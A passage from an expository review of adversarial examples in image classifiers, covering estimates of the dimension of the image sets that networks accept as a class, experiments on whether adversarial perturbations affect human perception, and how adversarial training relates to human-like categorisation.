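CLIP needs a different definition because it scores how well an image matches a text instead of choosing from a fixed list of labels. The score is a cosine similarity, where 1 is a perfect match. The researchers put an image in the set for a text if it scored at least 0.6. Photographs that fit a vague description such as "an image of a cat" typically score about 0.3, and static scores about 0.25.

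The control text was "kjdbfkw hsafj asjf gjkbg". The images that CLIP matched to this gibberish had the same estimated dimension as those it matched to descriptions of real scenes, and all of them looked like static. So the high dimension can't come from the meaning of the text. But the threshold for a match is twice the score of an ordinary photograph, so typical photographs of cats are not in CLIP's set for "a photo of a cat". The set contains images that push CLIP's score far beyond its normal range, and it reveals little about which images CLIP would match to the word in ordinary use.

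### Eighteen networks compared

If an oversized set of accepted images causes vulnerability, more robust networks should have smaller sets. Salvatore and colleagues tested this on 18 CIFAR-10 networks from RobustBench, with robust accuracy from 0% to above 70%. By both measures, the estimated dimension of the sets fell as robust accuracy rose. Networks trained on ImageNet showed the same trend. None of the networks had been trained to reduce this dimension.

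They also recorded how far each search moved from its random starting image. The squared distance was about 600 for the sets with the lowest dimension and fell towards zero as the dimension rose. When they searched for the "truck" set starting from photographs of other classes instead of static, the distances were slightly shorter, but the networks ranked in much the same order.

Most of the collected images look like static to a person, even for networks with fairly good robust accuracy. A network with 43.21% robust accuracy produced nothing recognisable, and its classes had participation ratios between 1,397 (dogs) and 3,016 (frogs). At 60.04%, a recognisable dog and horse appeared, from classes with ratios of 307 and 289. At 71.07% there were a horse, a dog and a deer, at 140, 133 and 80. In each network the recognisable images came from the classes with the lowest ratios. (The paper also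 lists two-nearest-neighbour values above 2,000 for some of these classes. One such class would by itself lift a ten-class average above 200, and the paper puts the average for its most robust networks at about 150, so these values are probably misprints.)

Images from robust networks are also closer to photographs in how their power is spread across spatial frequencies. Photographs have most of their contrast at low frequencies, and their power falls roughly in inverse proportion to the square of the frequency. Images from the ordinary network have equal power at all frequencies, like static, and those from robust networks have a slope in between. But the main directions in which the images vary were hardly closer to those of photographs than expected by chance, even for the most robust networks.

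Adversarial training changes how a network responds to static. This is somewhat surprising, because the training uses only images within 8/255 of a photograph, and static is far from any photograph.

### Why a high dimension should mean a short distance

The argument linking dimension to vulnerability is that a class with more dimensions lies closer to most images. Similarly, most points in a room are far from a line but close to a thick slab that reaches from wall to wall. To quantify this, Salvatore and colleagues modelled a class as a filled ellipsoid with $d$ dimensions in a $D$-dimensional space and computed its distance from a random image $x_0$.

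Let $c$ be the ellipsoid's centre, also chosen at random in the cube. Each value of $x_0$ and of $c$ has variance 1/12, so each value of the difference $x_0-c$ has variance 1/6. In the $D-d$ directions where the ellipsoid has no width, nothing can reduce this difference, and the directions add $(D-d)/6$ to the squared distance on average. In the other $d$ directions, the difference has a length close to $\sqrt{d/6}$. If the ellipsoid reaches that far, these directions add nothing. If it doesn't, they add the square of the shortfall. Treating the ellipsoid as a ball whose radius is the root mean square of its axes gives

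$$\mathbb{E}[\text{distance}^2]\approx\frac{D-d}{6}+\max\left\{0,\ \sqrt{\frac d6}-R_{\text{eff}}\right\}^2,\qquad R_{\text{eff}}=\sqrt{\frac1d\sum_{i=1}^d r_i^2}$$

where the $r_i$ are the lengths of the axes, measured from the centre. For the comparison with CIFAR-10, the axes are spread evenly between 6 and 30, so $R_{\text{eff}}$ is about 19.3.

| Dimension $d$ | From directions without width | From the other directions | Squared distance |
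|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 510.3 | 0 | about 510 |
| 250 | 470.3 | 0 | about 470 |
| 3,060 | 2.0 | 10.9 | about 13 |
| 3,072 | 0 | 11.2 | about 11 |

The paper gives a squared distance of about 500 for a low dimension and about 50 for the full dimension. The first agrees with the formula, but the second is more than four times the formula's value. They differ because the formula replaces the ellipsoid with a ball of the same average size. An ellipsoid with some short axes is farther from a typical point than that ball is, because the point usually sticks out in the short directions. Solving for the nearest point on the ellipsoid itself gives about 52 at full dimension, so the paper's 50 is right for the model and the formula underestimates the distance.

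Either way, the distance shrinks a great deal but stays larger than the standard CIFAR-10 attack budget, which allows a squared length of about 3.0. At a squared distance of 50, the class is about four times as far away as an attacker may go (7.1 against 1.7 in unsquared distance). Even the formula's 11 is outside the budget. The model therefore explains why a class with more dimensions is closer, but not why real networks can be fooled within the budget.

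The ellipsoid also can't be used to estimate the number of accepted images. The researchers chose its axes so that its volume would roughly match the estimated volume of the ordinary network's set. But all possible images lie in a cube of volume 1, and an ellipsoid with these axes has a volume of more than $10^{250}$, so it extends far outside the cube. It describes how widely the samples are scattered, not how much of the cube the network accepts.

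### What plain static would score

The samples start as static, so it matters what static would score by itself. Chun, Canatar and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating Dimensionality of Neural Representations from Finite Samples*, show how the participation ratio depends on the amount of data. For independent random values their result reduces to

$$\frac{1}{d_{PR}}\approx\frac1N+\frac1D$$

with $N$ samples of $D$ values each. A million images of CIFAR-10 size give 3,063, and a million of ImageNet size give about 130,800. The two-nearest-neighbour score for static takes a rougher calculation, based on how close the nearest of a million random points should be.

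| Image size and measure | Static alone, calculated | Networks, reported |
|---|---|---|
| 3,072 values, participation ratio | 3,063 | about 3,000 (ordinary network) |
| 3,072 values, two-nearest-neighbour | about 460 | at least 500 (ordinary network) |
| 150,528 values, participation ratio | about 130,800 | over 130,000 (ResNet-50), over 135,000 (CLIP) |
| 150,528 values, two-nearest-neighbour | about 3,460 | at least 3,450 (CLIP) |

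The reported figures for ordinary networks are almost exactly what the starting images would have scored without any search. In the paper's other measurements, samples from these networks have the flat frequency profile of static, and the search hardly moved them. The figure of 3,000 therefore shows that almost any image of static has another image close to it that the network confidently calls a cat. This is adversarial vulnerability starting from static instead of photographs.

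It also weakens the second prediction. The dimension is calculated from the end points of the searches, and the distance is how far the same searches travelled. When searches end close to where they started, the sample is almost as scattered as the static it started from, so a high dimension and a short distance occur together largely because of the method. The correlation with robust accuracy doesn't have this problem, because RobustBench measured robust accuracy separately, with attacks on photographs.

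The figures for robust networks are more informative. The searches on them went a long way and ended with images that vary in far fewer directions than static does. But a squared distance of 600 is more than the 512 that separates two random images, so the search did not find the nearest member of the set. The researchers call their distances upper bounds.

### Dimension, nearness and volume

A set can have a high participation ratio and lie close to every image while containing only a tiny fraction of all images. For example, suppose an image is "bright" if its average value is above 0.526. In random static, the average of the 3,072 values has a mean of 0.5 and a standard deviation of about 0.005, so the threshold is five standard deviations above the mean and only about one static image in 3.5 million passes it. Yet raising every value by about 0.026 moves a typical static image above the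 threshold, and that change is within the standard budget of 8/255, or 0.031. Sampling the "bright" set by the method above, starting from static, would give a participation ratio of about 3,060.

Salvatore and colleagues write that the 3,000-dimensional set of images a network accepts as one class fills nearly all of image space. If this refers to volume, it can't be true of the average class. An image can have a probability above 0.9 for only one of the ten classes, so the ten sets don't overlap and each takes up, on average, at most a tenth of image space. Some may take up much less, as the set for the "bright" rule does.

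*A combination of noise and bilateral filters achieve supralinear and scalable adversarial robustness in CNNs* (2026) argues that adversarial images fill very little of the space around a photograph. If they filled much of it, adding random noise a few times would be enough to find one. It usually isn't, as Szegedy and colleagues had already found.

The word "dimension" is also misleading here because, in the strict sense, every one of these sets has the full 3,072 dimensions, for robust and fragile networks alike. A network's probabilities change continuously with its input, so if it gives an image a 95% probability of being a cat, it also gives more than 90% to every image within some tiny distance in every direction. *The Geometry of Manifold Learning* (2026) makes the point more precise. At any image, the probabilities of a classifier with $C$ classes stay constant, to first order, in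 all but at most $C-1$ directions. With ten classes and 3,072 input values, that leaves at least 3,063 directions in which a small step barely changes the probabilities. Networks differ in how far the set extends in these directions, and the participation ratio is an indirect measure of that.

### The human side of the comparison

The human figure of 10 to 20 comes from photographs. Other estimates agree that photographs have few dimensions. Pope, Zhu and colleagues (2021), in *The Intrinsic Dimension of Images and Its Impact on Learning*, got between 13 and 26 for CIFAR-10 and between 26 and 43 for ImageNet, with a method that they first checked on artificial images of known dimension. (They preferred it to two-nearest-neighbour, which gave unreasonable results on some of their images.)

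But a collection of photographs is closer to a narrow sample of what people have seen than to the set of all images they would call cats. The network's set, by contrast, includes every image the network accepts as a cat. If the researchers had treated the network as they treated people, and kept only the cat photographs it labels correctly with confidence, its set would also have a dimension of about 10.

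The same happens in reverse if you show people images from outside the collection. A cat photograph with a little static still shows a cat. Pope and colleagues used this kind of noise to raise the dimension of real datasets, because static that varies in $k$ directions gives the data at least $k$ dimensions. Faint static would affect the two-nearest-neighbour estimate most, because it depends on tiny distances, and would barely change the participation ratio.

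Stronger static would change the ratio too. Suppose cat photographs have a participation ratio of 10 and a variance of 0.06 per value, about what CIFAR-10 photographs have. Shrink each one to a quarter of the frame's area and fill the rest with fresh static every time. The cat then contributes a total variance of about 46 and the static about 192, spread over 2,304 directions:

$$d_{PR}\approx\frac{(46+192)^2}{\dfrac{46^2}{10}+\dfrac{192^2}{2304}}\approx 250$$

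That equals the average for the most robust networks. A cat this small would be hard to make out in an image 32 pixels across, but anyone could see it in a larger image, where the calculation gives much the same result. So the human set has a participation ratio of at least a few hundred if we build the sample this way, and nobody knows how high it could go. Including drawings, cartoons, and cats with unnatural colors or clothes would raise it further.

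None of this closes the gap between people and ordinary networks. Changing every value in an image of static by 3% is often enough to make an ordinary network classify it as a cat, but it doesn't make the image look like a cat to anyone. We can see this difference without estimating dimension. The dimension estimates can't give the ratio that the word "exponential" implies, because nobody has measured the size of the human set or the network's set. Salvatore and colleagues looked at the samples and judged that people would reject them, which is surely right for the static. The images from the more robust networks are borderline, and an experiment with participants would be a better way to settle how people would classify them.

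### Does a smaller set make a network robust?

A threshold of 0.9 is stricter for some networks than for others. Salvatore and colleagues note that in their ImageNet experiments, robust networks are only 60% to 70% confident in photographs they classify correctly, while ordinary networks often reach 85% or more. They lowered the threshold to 0.8 for ImageNet, but robust networks usually fall short of that too. A robust network's set therefore contains only images that it classifies with more confidence than a typical real photograph, and is bound to be smaller and farther away than it would be at a lower threshold. If adversarial training had the same effect on confidence in the CIFAR-10 networks, some of the correlation between dimension and robust accuracy comes from this choice of threshold. Setting each network's threshold at its usual confidence in real photographs would show how much.

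An earlier study with two of the same researchers, *What does a deep neural network confidently perceive?* (Fort, Cubuk and colleagues, 2022), found a correlation in the opposite direction. The researchers took random flat slices of the space of images, each passing through a training photograph from outside the target class, and searched each slice for an image that the network would assign to that class. Two flat sets in a space of $D$ dimensions generally meet if their dimensions add up to at least $D$. So if the search starts to succeed reliably in slices of dimension $d^*$, the class has a dimension of about $D-d^*$.

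Every CIFAR-10 class measured this way in a well-trained network had a dimension above 3,000. Classes had higher dimensions in networks that were wider, were trained on more images, or coped better with random noise and 15 common kinds of image damage, and lower dimensions in networks trained on shuffled labels. The only exception to the pattern was averaging the predictions of several networks, which improved accuracy but lowered the dimension.

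The two studies don't directly contradict each other, because the 2022 study tested random damage and the 2026 study tested attacks. Adversarial training can make a network worse at handling some kinds of damage, such as fog. The slicing method also doesn't start from static. Still, a network can evidently become more robust in one sense while accepting a larger set of images, so a smaller set isn't always safer.

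Salvatore and colleagues go beyond correlation and claim that a network can't be robust unless the dimension of its sets falls to roughly the human level. The theorem of Pal and colleagues suggests an exception. Their robust classifier gives each class everything within a short distance of that class's photographs, and the argument holds however the classifier labels the rest of the cube. If it labeled all the rest "truck", its truck set would include nearly every image of static and have close to the maximum dimension, but a cat photograph would still be safe from any attack within the budget. Real networks may have no practical way to learn such a solution. The example shows only that a network could in principle be robust near photographs and still accept static as a truck.

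The researchers also argue that non-robust features can't be the whole explanation, since robust networks seem to shrink the entire set of images they accept, not just ignore certain patterns. The "bright" rule suggests that these two effects may be hard to tell apart. It adds up thousands of tiny signals, which is why it accepts static after only a small change. A network that gave less weight to such signals would need larger changes before it accepted static as a cat, and its set would also have a lower dimension when measured by this sampling method. A high dimension could then be a symptom of reliance on weak signals.

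This account adds to the earlier geometric ones a quantity that training can change. The number of input values and the dimension of the photographs are fixed, but a developer could try to shrink the set of images that a network accepts and see whether photographs become harder to attack. The comparison can't answer this because it used 18 existing networks without changing them. The one older experiment that comes close is discouraging. Goodfellow and colleagues trained a digit network to reject static, but it still failed on static altered by a single gradient step.

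## Do perturbations made for models also change what people see?

Salvatore and colleagues looked at the images their networks accepted as cats and judged that people would reject them. Other researchers have shown participants similar images, as well as photographs with small adversarial perturbations. Nobody can compute an attack directly from a brain, so researchers optimise an image against one or more networks and then check whether the effect transfers to people.

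A perturbation could change what people see, so that someone looking at a photograph of a dog reports a cat. It could also leave them seeing a dog but make them lean slightly towards "cat" when they have to choose between two answers and have no better reason to prefer either. Such a bias means that human vision picks up some of the signal that fools a network, but not that the signal fools people.

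### Photographs shown for a fraction of a second

Elsayed, Shankar and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarial Examples that Fool both Computer Vision and Time-Limited Humans*, designed perturbations with a good chance of fooling people. They optimised each one against ten ImageNet networks at once, because an attack that fools many networks is more likely to fool another one. They also placed a layer in front of each network that blurs an image more towards its edges, as the eye does, so that the attack couldn't rely on detail that people would miss. The largest change to any pixel value was 32 out of 255, four times the standard CIFAR-10 limit and large enough for people to see.

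In each session, the 38 participants sorted photographs into two categories: cats and dogs, spiders and snakes, or broccoli and cabbage. Each photograph appeared for 63 milliseconds (71 in some sessions), followed by ten random high-contrast patterns to cut short further processing, and the participant pressed one of two buttons. At that speed people make mistakes even on unaltered photographs, so a small effect on accuracy is easier to measure. The brain also has less time to use its feedback connections, which the networks lack.

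Any added noise can make a photograph harder to recognise, so as a control the team flipped each perturbation upside down before adding it. Flipping keeps the amount of disturbance the same, but the flipped perturbation hardly affects networks. People did worse when the perturbation was the right way up. Their accuracy was lower than with the flipped perturbation in 61 of 91 cases, counting each category pair that a person worked on as one case. In *Subtle adversarial image manipulations influence both human and machine perception*, Veerabadran, Goldman and colleagues (2023) put the increase in the error rate at 4 to 9 percentage points. Their experiment had the same number of participants for each category pair as the team's, so it is probably the same data and not a replication.

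In another condition, neither answer was right. Someone sorting cats and dogs might see an aeroplane perturbed towards "dog", with pixel values changed by up to 40 out of 255. People chose the attack's target more than half the time for all three pairs of classes, whereas noise that only degraded the picture would have favoured neither answer. The effect was reliable only when people answered quickly.

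This is good evidence that perturbations bias what people perceive in a brief glimpse, but weaker evidence that people and networks respond to the same features. When Veerabadran and colleagues gave people unlimited time to tell cats from dogs, participants still erred on 13.5% of the images with the perturbation the right way up, compared with 8.9% with the flipped one. The team concedes that part of the original effect may come from perturbations covering the parts of a photograph that distinguish the two animals. A flipped perturbation would no longer line up with those parts. Most people with time to look still named the right animal, and Elsayed and colleagues also report that typical images from their experiment did not fool viewers without a time limit.

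### Guessing the label of a meaningless pattern

Fooling images look meaningless to people, but a network confidently assigns them to a familiar category. Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune published a well-known set in 2015, made with an evolutionary algorithm that alters images at random and keeps the versions that raise the network's confidence. Some consist of regular shapes, such as the parallel red lines that a network labels "baseball". Others look like coloured television static, and a network may label one of them "robin".

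Zhou and Firestone (2019), in *Humans can decipher adversarial images*, tested the common assumption that people cannot make sense of such images. They ran eight online experiments with 1,800 people in total. In seven, they told participants that a machine had given surprising answers to some pictures and asked them to guess those answers. In the simplest version, about 200 people saw 48 fooling images, each with the network's label and a label from a different fooling image below it. They picked the network's label 74% of the time, compared with 50% by chance.

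For the other experiments, Zhou and Firestone mainly reported how many participants and images beat chance, and the share of participants was usually close to 90%. Dujmović, Malhotra and Bowers (2020), in *What do adversarial images tell us about human vision?*, objected that this measure doesn't show how often people agree with the network. With 48 labels to choose from, a participant who matched the network on 2 of 48 images counted as beating chance, and blindfolded participants would reach 45% on this measure. Dujmović and colleagues instead calculated the average agreement from the same data.

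| Images and task | Participants above chance | Average agreement with the network | Guessing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 48 fooling images, network's label or a random one | 98% | 74.2% | 50% |
| Same images, network's first or second choice | 91% | 61.6% | 50% |
| Same images, all 48 labels | 88% | 10.1% | 2.1% |
| Same images and labels, but the question is "What is this?" | 90% | 10.0% | 2.1% |
| Eight static-like images, pick the one that fits a label | 81% | 29.0% | 12.5% |
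| Handwritten digits with altered pixels, original digit not allowed | 89% | 16.0% | 11.1% |
| Photographs with a patch of noise in one corner | 87% | 73.5% | 50% |
| Computer-generated objects with altered surfaces | 83% | 59.6% | 50% |

On average, people agreed with the network more often than chance in every experiment. But in the two experiments where they could choose from all 48 labels, they matched the network on only about one image in ten, and none of the 335 participants matched it on as many as half of the images. Agreement also varied greatly between images. The image the network labelled "chainlink fence" looks like a chain-link fence, but on 21 of the 48 images people agreed with the network no more often than chance.

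Dujmović and colleagues then ran their own experiments, in which they showed 100 people ten of the fooling images with a choice of four labels for each. One was the network's own label, and the other three named objects that share an obvious visual feature with the image. An image of a glowing orange curve, which the network labelled "volcano", came with "lighter", "missile" and "table lamp" as alternatives. People chose the network's label 28.5% of the time, where guessing would give 25%. Another 100 people saw the same images with random alternatives and chose the network's label 49.8% of the time. So in the original experiments, people were probably ruling out labels that didn't fit a colour or a curve and guessing among the rest.

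The researchers picked the competing labels by eye to tempt people, which was bound to lower agreement. The comparison still seems fair, because the network's 1,000 options included all of these labels and it was more than 99% confident in its choice. People shown a photograph of an erupting volcano would easily choose "volcano" over "table lamp".

The choice of images matters as much as the choice of labels. Nguyen and colleagues had made five images for each label, and Dujmović and colleagues asked 100 people which of the five looked most like the label and which looked least like it. New participants agreed with the network well above chance on the images chosen as most like the label and below chance on those chosen as least like it, although the network was equally confident in both. The team also made its own static-like images, and people who had to pick which of three matched a label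 did no better than chance on any image. In another test, the team used 20 images that at least nine out of ten networks labelled alike. People again agreed with the networks above chance when the alternatives were random, but slightly below chance when the alternatives were competitive.

Zhou and Firestone's interpretation fits both sets of results. People distinguish between looking like something and appearing to be that thing. For example, a cloud can look like a dog without anyone taking it for one. A classifier can't make this distinction, because it has to return the best label from its list. The experiments show that some fooling images resemble what their labels name, which contradicts the claim that people can make nothing of them. But they don't show that people would put the images in those categories, so they do little to weaken the claim that a network accepts as volcanoes many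 images that people would reject.

### Choosing between two nearly identical photographs

The fooling images and the perturbations of Elsayed and colleagues are easy to see. Veerabadran and colleagues tested perturbation budgets of 2, 4, 8 and 16 out of 255, which are close to those used in attacks on networks, and let people look for as long as they liked. Participants saw two versions of one photograph and chose the one that looked more like a cat, for example. Both versions show the same scene, so the scene gives no reason to choose either. The team tried three designs, each with just under 400 people recruited online.

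| Photograph | Version A | Version B | Choices of version A, above 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| A cat | Perturbed to look more like a cat to networks | Perturbed to look less like a cat to networks | 3 to 5 points |
| Something else | Perturbed towards "cat" | Same perturbation, mirrored left to right | 5 to 7 points |
| Something else, such as an omelette | Perturbed towards "cat" | Perturbed towards another category, such as "truck" | 5 to 7 points |

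The last column gives 95% confidence intervals for the average over all four budgets and four target categories. People leaned towards the attack's target for every category, and the effect grew with the budget.

The cat photograph is inconclusive because an attack might make a cat look more or less like a cat just by sharpening or blurring it. In the mirrored perturbation test, people found the unmirrored version more distorted and could have chosen it for that reason, although a control experiment suggested that they didn't. The omelette design avoids both problems, because the same two images led to different choices depending on whether the question was about cats or trucks, which neither blur nor visible damage can explain. However, the question is odd, and people may have understood it in different ways.

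The effect is very small. In the omelette design, with a budget of 2 out of 255, people's choices followed the attack on 52% of trials. A network that the researchers had not used to build the attack followed it on 85.3%. To compare these figures, suppose that an observer's impression of which version looks more like a cat varies randomly from trial to trial, following a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1. If the perturbation shifts this impression by $\Delta$, the observer follows the attack with probability $\Phi(\Delta)$. Then

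$$\Phi(0.05)\approx 52\%,\qquad \Phi(1.05)\approx 85.3\%$$

so the shift for the network is about 21 times the shift for people.

A shift of 0.05 would hardly affect someone who only had to name the animal in a photograph. If a dog photograph is three units away from the point where the observer would call it a cat, the shift raises the error rate from about 13.5 to 15.9 in 10,000. A forced choice can therefore reveal an influence that has no visible effect on ordinary recognition. Veerabadran and colleagues found few errors when people classified single images, even at a perturbation budget of 16 out of 255.

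Some of the gap between people and the network comes from lapses of attention, since anyone who isn't looking will be right half the time. People and networks also differ in which images influence them most. Images that influenced a network more tended to influence people more, but the rank correlation was only 0.13 to 0.29.

The type of network used to make a perturbation also affects how people respond to it. Veerabadran and colleagues made perturbations of magnitude 16 out of 255 with a convolutional network and with a self-attention network, which can relate any part of an image to any other part. When 396 people had to choose which of the two images looked more like the target, they picked the one made with the self-attention network 10 to 13 percentage points more often than an even split. The self-attention perturbations had more of their structure along edges, and people tended to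 prefer the image whose perturbation had stronger edges. People may therefore be responding partly to faint changes in contours.

These experiments are the best evidence that ordinary adversarial perturbations contain something human vision can use. But they show only a weak bias, so the practical difference between a person and an ordinary network remains almost as large as before.

### When people report a different animal

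Perturbations affect people more strongly when they are made by attacking networks that have had adversarial training. In *Robustified ANNs Reveal Wormholes Between Human Category Percepts* ("ANNs" are artificial neural networks), Gaziv, Lee and DiCarlo (2023) built perturbations from an ordinary ResNet-50 and three adversarially trained versions of it. They showed the images online to 119 people for 200 milliseconds each, with no pattern afterwards to interrupt processing. Participants chose one of nine kinds of animal, such as dog, frog or crab, with no time limit. To correct for random answers, the researchers measured how often each person got a very easy question wrong.

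The perturbations were limited by their $L_2$ length instead of by the largest change to any value. When perturbations of length 30 came from a network trained against attacks of length 3, about 90% of people's answers no longer named the animal in the original photograph. Perturbations of the same length from the ordinary network had almost no effect. The results were much the same for exposures between 100 and 800 milliseconds.

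The team could also steer people toward reporting a chosen animal. With the same network and perturbation length, 60% of answers named the intended target, compared with about 11% expected from guessing among nine options. Blending in a photograph of the target animal, within the same budget, had no effect. This is much stronger evidence of a changed percept than the agreement on fooling images, because the original animal was always on the list and people usually passed over it. For fooling images, no option was correct, so people had to settle for a resemblance.

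How small is a perturbation of length 30? Gaziv and colleagues call it small because two ImageNet photographs are typically about 130 apart, and because random noise of that length doesn't affect which object people see. But spread evenly over the 150,528 values of an image, it changes each one by about 20 out of 255. It is also two and a half times as long as the longest perturbation that a limit of 8/255 would allow at this image size, which is

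$$\sqrt{150{,}528}\times\tfrac{8}{255}\approx 12.2$$

The effect begins with shorter perturbations, since people chose the target on about 10% of trials at a length of 9. But the images that people got "wrong" 90% of the time are not almost identical to the originals, so the result doesn't support Shafahi's theorem.

The method also worked on photographs from other sources. People named the target in 51% of answers for photographs of the same kinds of animal, and in 55% for arbitrary pictures from the internet. When the images were made from static, people named the target in 70% of answers. Some of those answers may reflect mere resemblance, because the images for some targets were often unconvincing and there was no original animal to choose instead.

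The people in this experiment may not have been fooled. If a network adds enough of a frog to a dog photograph that people report a frog, the picture may actually show a frog. Elsayed and colleagues had foreseen this problem. When people see an image only briefly, their untimed answer can serve as the correct one, but if that answer changes too, researchers need another standard for what the image shows. Either way, a robust network and a person change their answers in response to much the same perturbations, though people needed about twice the perturbation strength that a separately trained network of the same type did. This finding weakens the claim that human and machine vision differ in kind more than any other result here does, but only for adversarially trained networks, and it confirms the difference for ordinary ones.

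The CIFAR-10 images that Bartoldson and colleagues judged invalid also came from attacks on a network with strong adversarial training. Many of these images misled people too, which fits the results of Gaziv and colleagues. In both experiments, people may not recover the original category even with more time. Bartoldson and colleagues also trained networks of 6 to 316 million weights on up to 100 million synthetic images and fitted formulas to the results. By extrapolating the formulas to unlimited computing power and perfect synthetic images, they predicted that robust accuracy would level off near 90%, close to their 90% estimate for people. They take this match as a sign that images which no longer fit their labels limit both people and networks.

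That is plausible, but the match could be a coincidence, because the human study was very small and the network figure is extrapolated far beyond the best result of 74%. The researchers estimate that reaching human performance would take about $10^{30}$ arithmetic operations, or some 3,000 years on 25,000 high-end chips.

### Seeing a perturbation and ignoring it

People may resist ordinary attacks because their eyes can't register the changes. Zhou and Firestone made this argument about perturbations like the one that makes a network classify a panda as a gibbon. Some of those changes are too small to alter any pixel on a standard monitor. If this explanation is right, people's resistance is due to the limits of the eye and the screen, and is weak evidence about how people categorise what they see.

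Redgrave and Czajka (2025), in *Salient Information Preserving Adversarial Training Improves Clean and Robust Accuracy*, tested when people notice adversarial perturbations. They showed 330 people 50 images of birds each and asked whether each image had been altered. The images were ten photographs, each shown unaltered and with perturbation budgets of 1/255, 2/255, 4/255 and 8/255. People answered correctly more than 80% of the time at 8/255 and more than half the time at 4/255, but almost always missed perturbations of 1/255.

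Participants knew that some images were perturbed, had seen examples, and saw each bird several times, so people who aren't looking for perturbations would probably notice fewer of them. Participants rarely reported a perturbation in images with the smallest one, so they probably rarely reported one in untouched images either. False reports therefore probably didn't inflate the detection rates much.

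Ordinary networks trained on the same bird photographs fail almost completely at 1/255, where the accuracy of Redgrave and Czajka's ResNet-50 fell to 0.15%, from 73.7% on clean images. The limits of human eyesight could explain much of the difference between people and networks for changes this small, but they are a less convincing explanation at 8/255, where most people in the survey could see that something was wrong with the picture. Veerabadran and colleagues' participants still named objects correctly at 16/255. People evidently see a change and disregard it, at least when the perturbation comes from an ordinary network. However, they can notice that a picture looks odd without seeing the exact pattern that a network uses.

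Dujmović and colleagues reject the eyesight explanation for similar reasons. The same algorithm produced some fooling images that people could match to their labels and others that they couldn't, and it is unlikely that only the second group depended on invisible detail. Networks also make mistakes when an object's colour or pose changes, and people see those changes perfectly well. Veerabadran and colleagues cite a brain imaging study in which early visual areas responded differently to adversarial perturbations and to random noise. At least some of the difference between the two therefore reaches the brain, though that alone doesn't mean that it affects recognition.

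All these experiments may underestimate how vulnerable people are, because every attack used a network as a stand-in for the brain, and a closer stand-in might work better. Veerabadran and colleagues describe an experiment by Yuan and colleagues, who trained a network to respond like face-selective neurons in macaque monkeys and then used it to push images towards a target category. Both monkeys and people responded as the network predicted, but the changes were easy to see. Nobody has yet shown that an attack can change what people see when they have time to look, while remaining as hard to notice as the perturbations that cause errors in ordinary networks.

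## Does adversarial training make a model categorise as people do?

Perturbations made with adversarially trained networks can change which animal people report seeing, while equally large ones made with an ordinary network hardly affect their answers. Adversarial training may therefore bring a network's categories closer to people's, as well as protect it against small changes. Studies of gradients and of brain models support this, but tests with images far from any training photograph count against it.

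### Gradients that people can interpret

The gradient of a network's error has one number for each input value, so you can display it as a picture. Each number shows how the error would change if that value rose slightly, and the fast gradient sign method uses these numbers to choose its step. The picture looks like noise for an ordinary network, but Tsipras and colleagues found that it follows the edges and other visible parts of the object when the network is adversarially trained. Large perturbations that change such a network's answer also tend to make the image look like the new class.

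Their example with one strong and 400 weak features shows why. The gradient of a linear classifier is a multiple of its feature weights, $w_i$. Suppose that an attacker may move every feature by $\epsilon$, and that feature $i$ has an average value of $\mu_i$ in favour of the right label. If the weights are positive, the average score for the right label under attack is

$$\sum_i w_i\,(\mu_i-\epsilon)$$

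With $\epsilon=0.2$, each weak feature contributes $0.1-0.2=-0.1$ per unit of weight, and the strong one contributes $0.9-0.2=0.7$. Adversarial training therefore reduces the weak features' weights to zero, so the gradient has a single non-zero entry. After ordinary training, the gradient is spread over all the weak features.

In a photograph, this means discarding patterns that the perturbation budget can reverse. Researchers choose the budget to approximate what people don't notice, so the remaining patterns tend to be visible, but they aren't necessarily the ones people use. For example, if most pictures of aeroplanes have blue backgrounds, a robust network may still rely on the blue, because the attack is too weak to remove it.

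### Predicted brain responses

McNeal and Ratan Murty (2025), in *Targeted Perturbations Reveal Brain-Like Local Coding Axes in Robustified, but Not Standard*, found a similar contrast in models of the brain. They used existing recordings of four people who each viewed the same 1,000 photographs three times in an fMRI scanner, which measures changes in blood flow linked to brain activity. The recordings covered three brain regions, which respond most to faces, bodies and places respectively. They fitted linear formulas to predict the recorded responses from the values in one layer of a network, using 14 ordinary networks and several adversarially trained versions of ResNet-50. The ordinary and the robust networks predicted responses to new photographs about equally well.

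McNeal and Ratan Murty then looked for the small change to a photograph that would shift the prediction most:

$$s=\max_{\|\delta\|_2\le 5}\big|\,g(f(x+\delta))-g(f(x))\,\big|$$

Here $f$ is the network up to the chosen layer and $g$ is the fitted formula. In pilot tests, people could not detect changes of this size. The changes altered the ordinary networks' predictions a lot, while random noise of the same size had little effect. A change made for one ordinary network barely affected the others. The robust networks' predictions changed much less.

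Next, they increased the perturbation until it produced a fixed shift in the prediction. With robust networks, perturbations aimed at the face region made a picture look more like a face or less like one. Those that raised the predicted response of the place region turned people into parts of the background, and those aimed at the body region emphasised or removed body parts. With ordinary networks, the pictures did not visibly change.

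This is weaker evidence than it sounds, because the "responses" are a network's predictions, which McNeal and Ratan Murty say still need testing, and nobody scanned people while they looked at the altered pictures. Ordinary networks also reached the target shift with much smaller perturbations, so their pictures had less room to change visibly. Gaziv and colleagues' experiment was a fairer comparison, because it used perturbations of the same length for both kinds of network.

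Experiments on monkeys give more direct evidence. *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization* (Reznik, Sipper and colleagues, 2026) cites experiments in which images made with adversarially trained networks changed activity in the monkeys' visual cortex. In one, from 2026, such networks gave researchers stronger control over this activity than ordinary networks did.

### How robust the best networks are

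According to Bunzel, the newest network on the RobustBench leaderboard as of July 2026 dated from 2024. The table lists the leading entries against $L_\infty$ attacks. The leaderboard includes only defences that someone has submitted.

| Dataset and budget | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy | Best undefended classifier, clean | Source of robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 93.68% | 73.71% | 99.50% | Croce and colleagues |
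| CIFAR-100, 8/255 | 75.13% | 44.78% | 96.08% | Bunzel |
| ImageNet, 4/255 | 78.80% | 62.12% | 91.00% | Bunzel |

Bartoldson and colleagues trained the CIFAR-10 network in the table. A different network is first in Bunzel's ranking, with 75.28%, but that figure comes from AutoAttack alone. The same network has 73.10% on RobustBench, probably because RobustBench's maintainers also accept results from attacks designed for a particular defence. The leading ImageNet network uses the same defence method as this network, so its 62.12%, also from AutoAttack alone, may be too high as well.

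Adversarial training still lowers accuracy on clean images. Bunzel compared 30 robust ImageNet networks with undefended networks of the same design and found that the robust ones were on average 8.5 percentage points less accurate.

A network with high robust accuracy can still fail on some changes that people cope with, as Yin and colleagues showed in tests with simulated fog.

### Images that a network represents as the same

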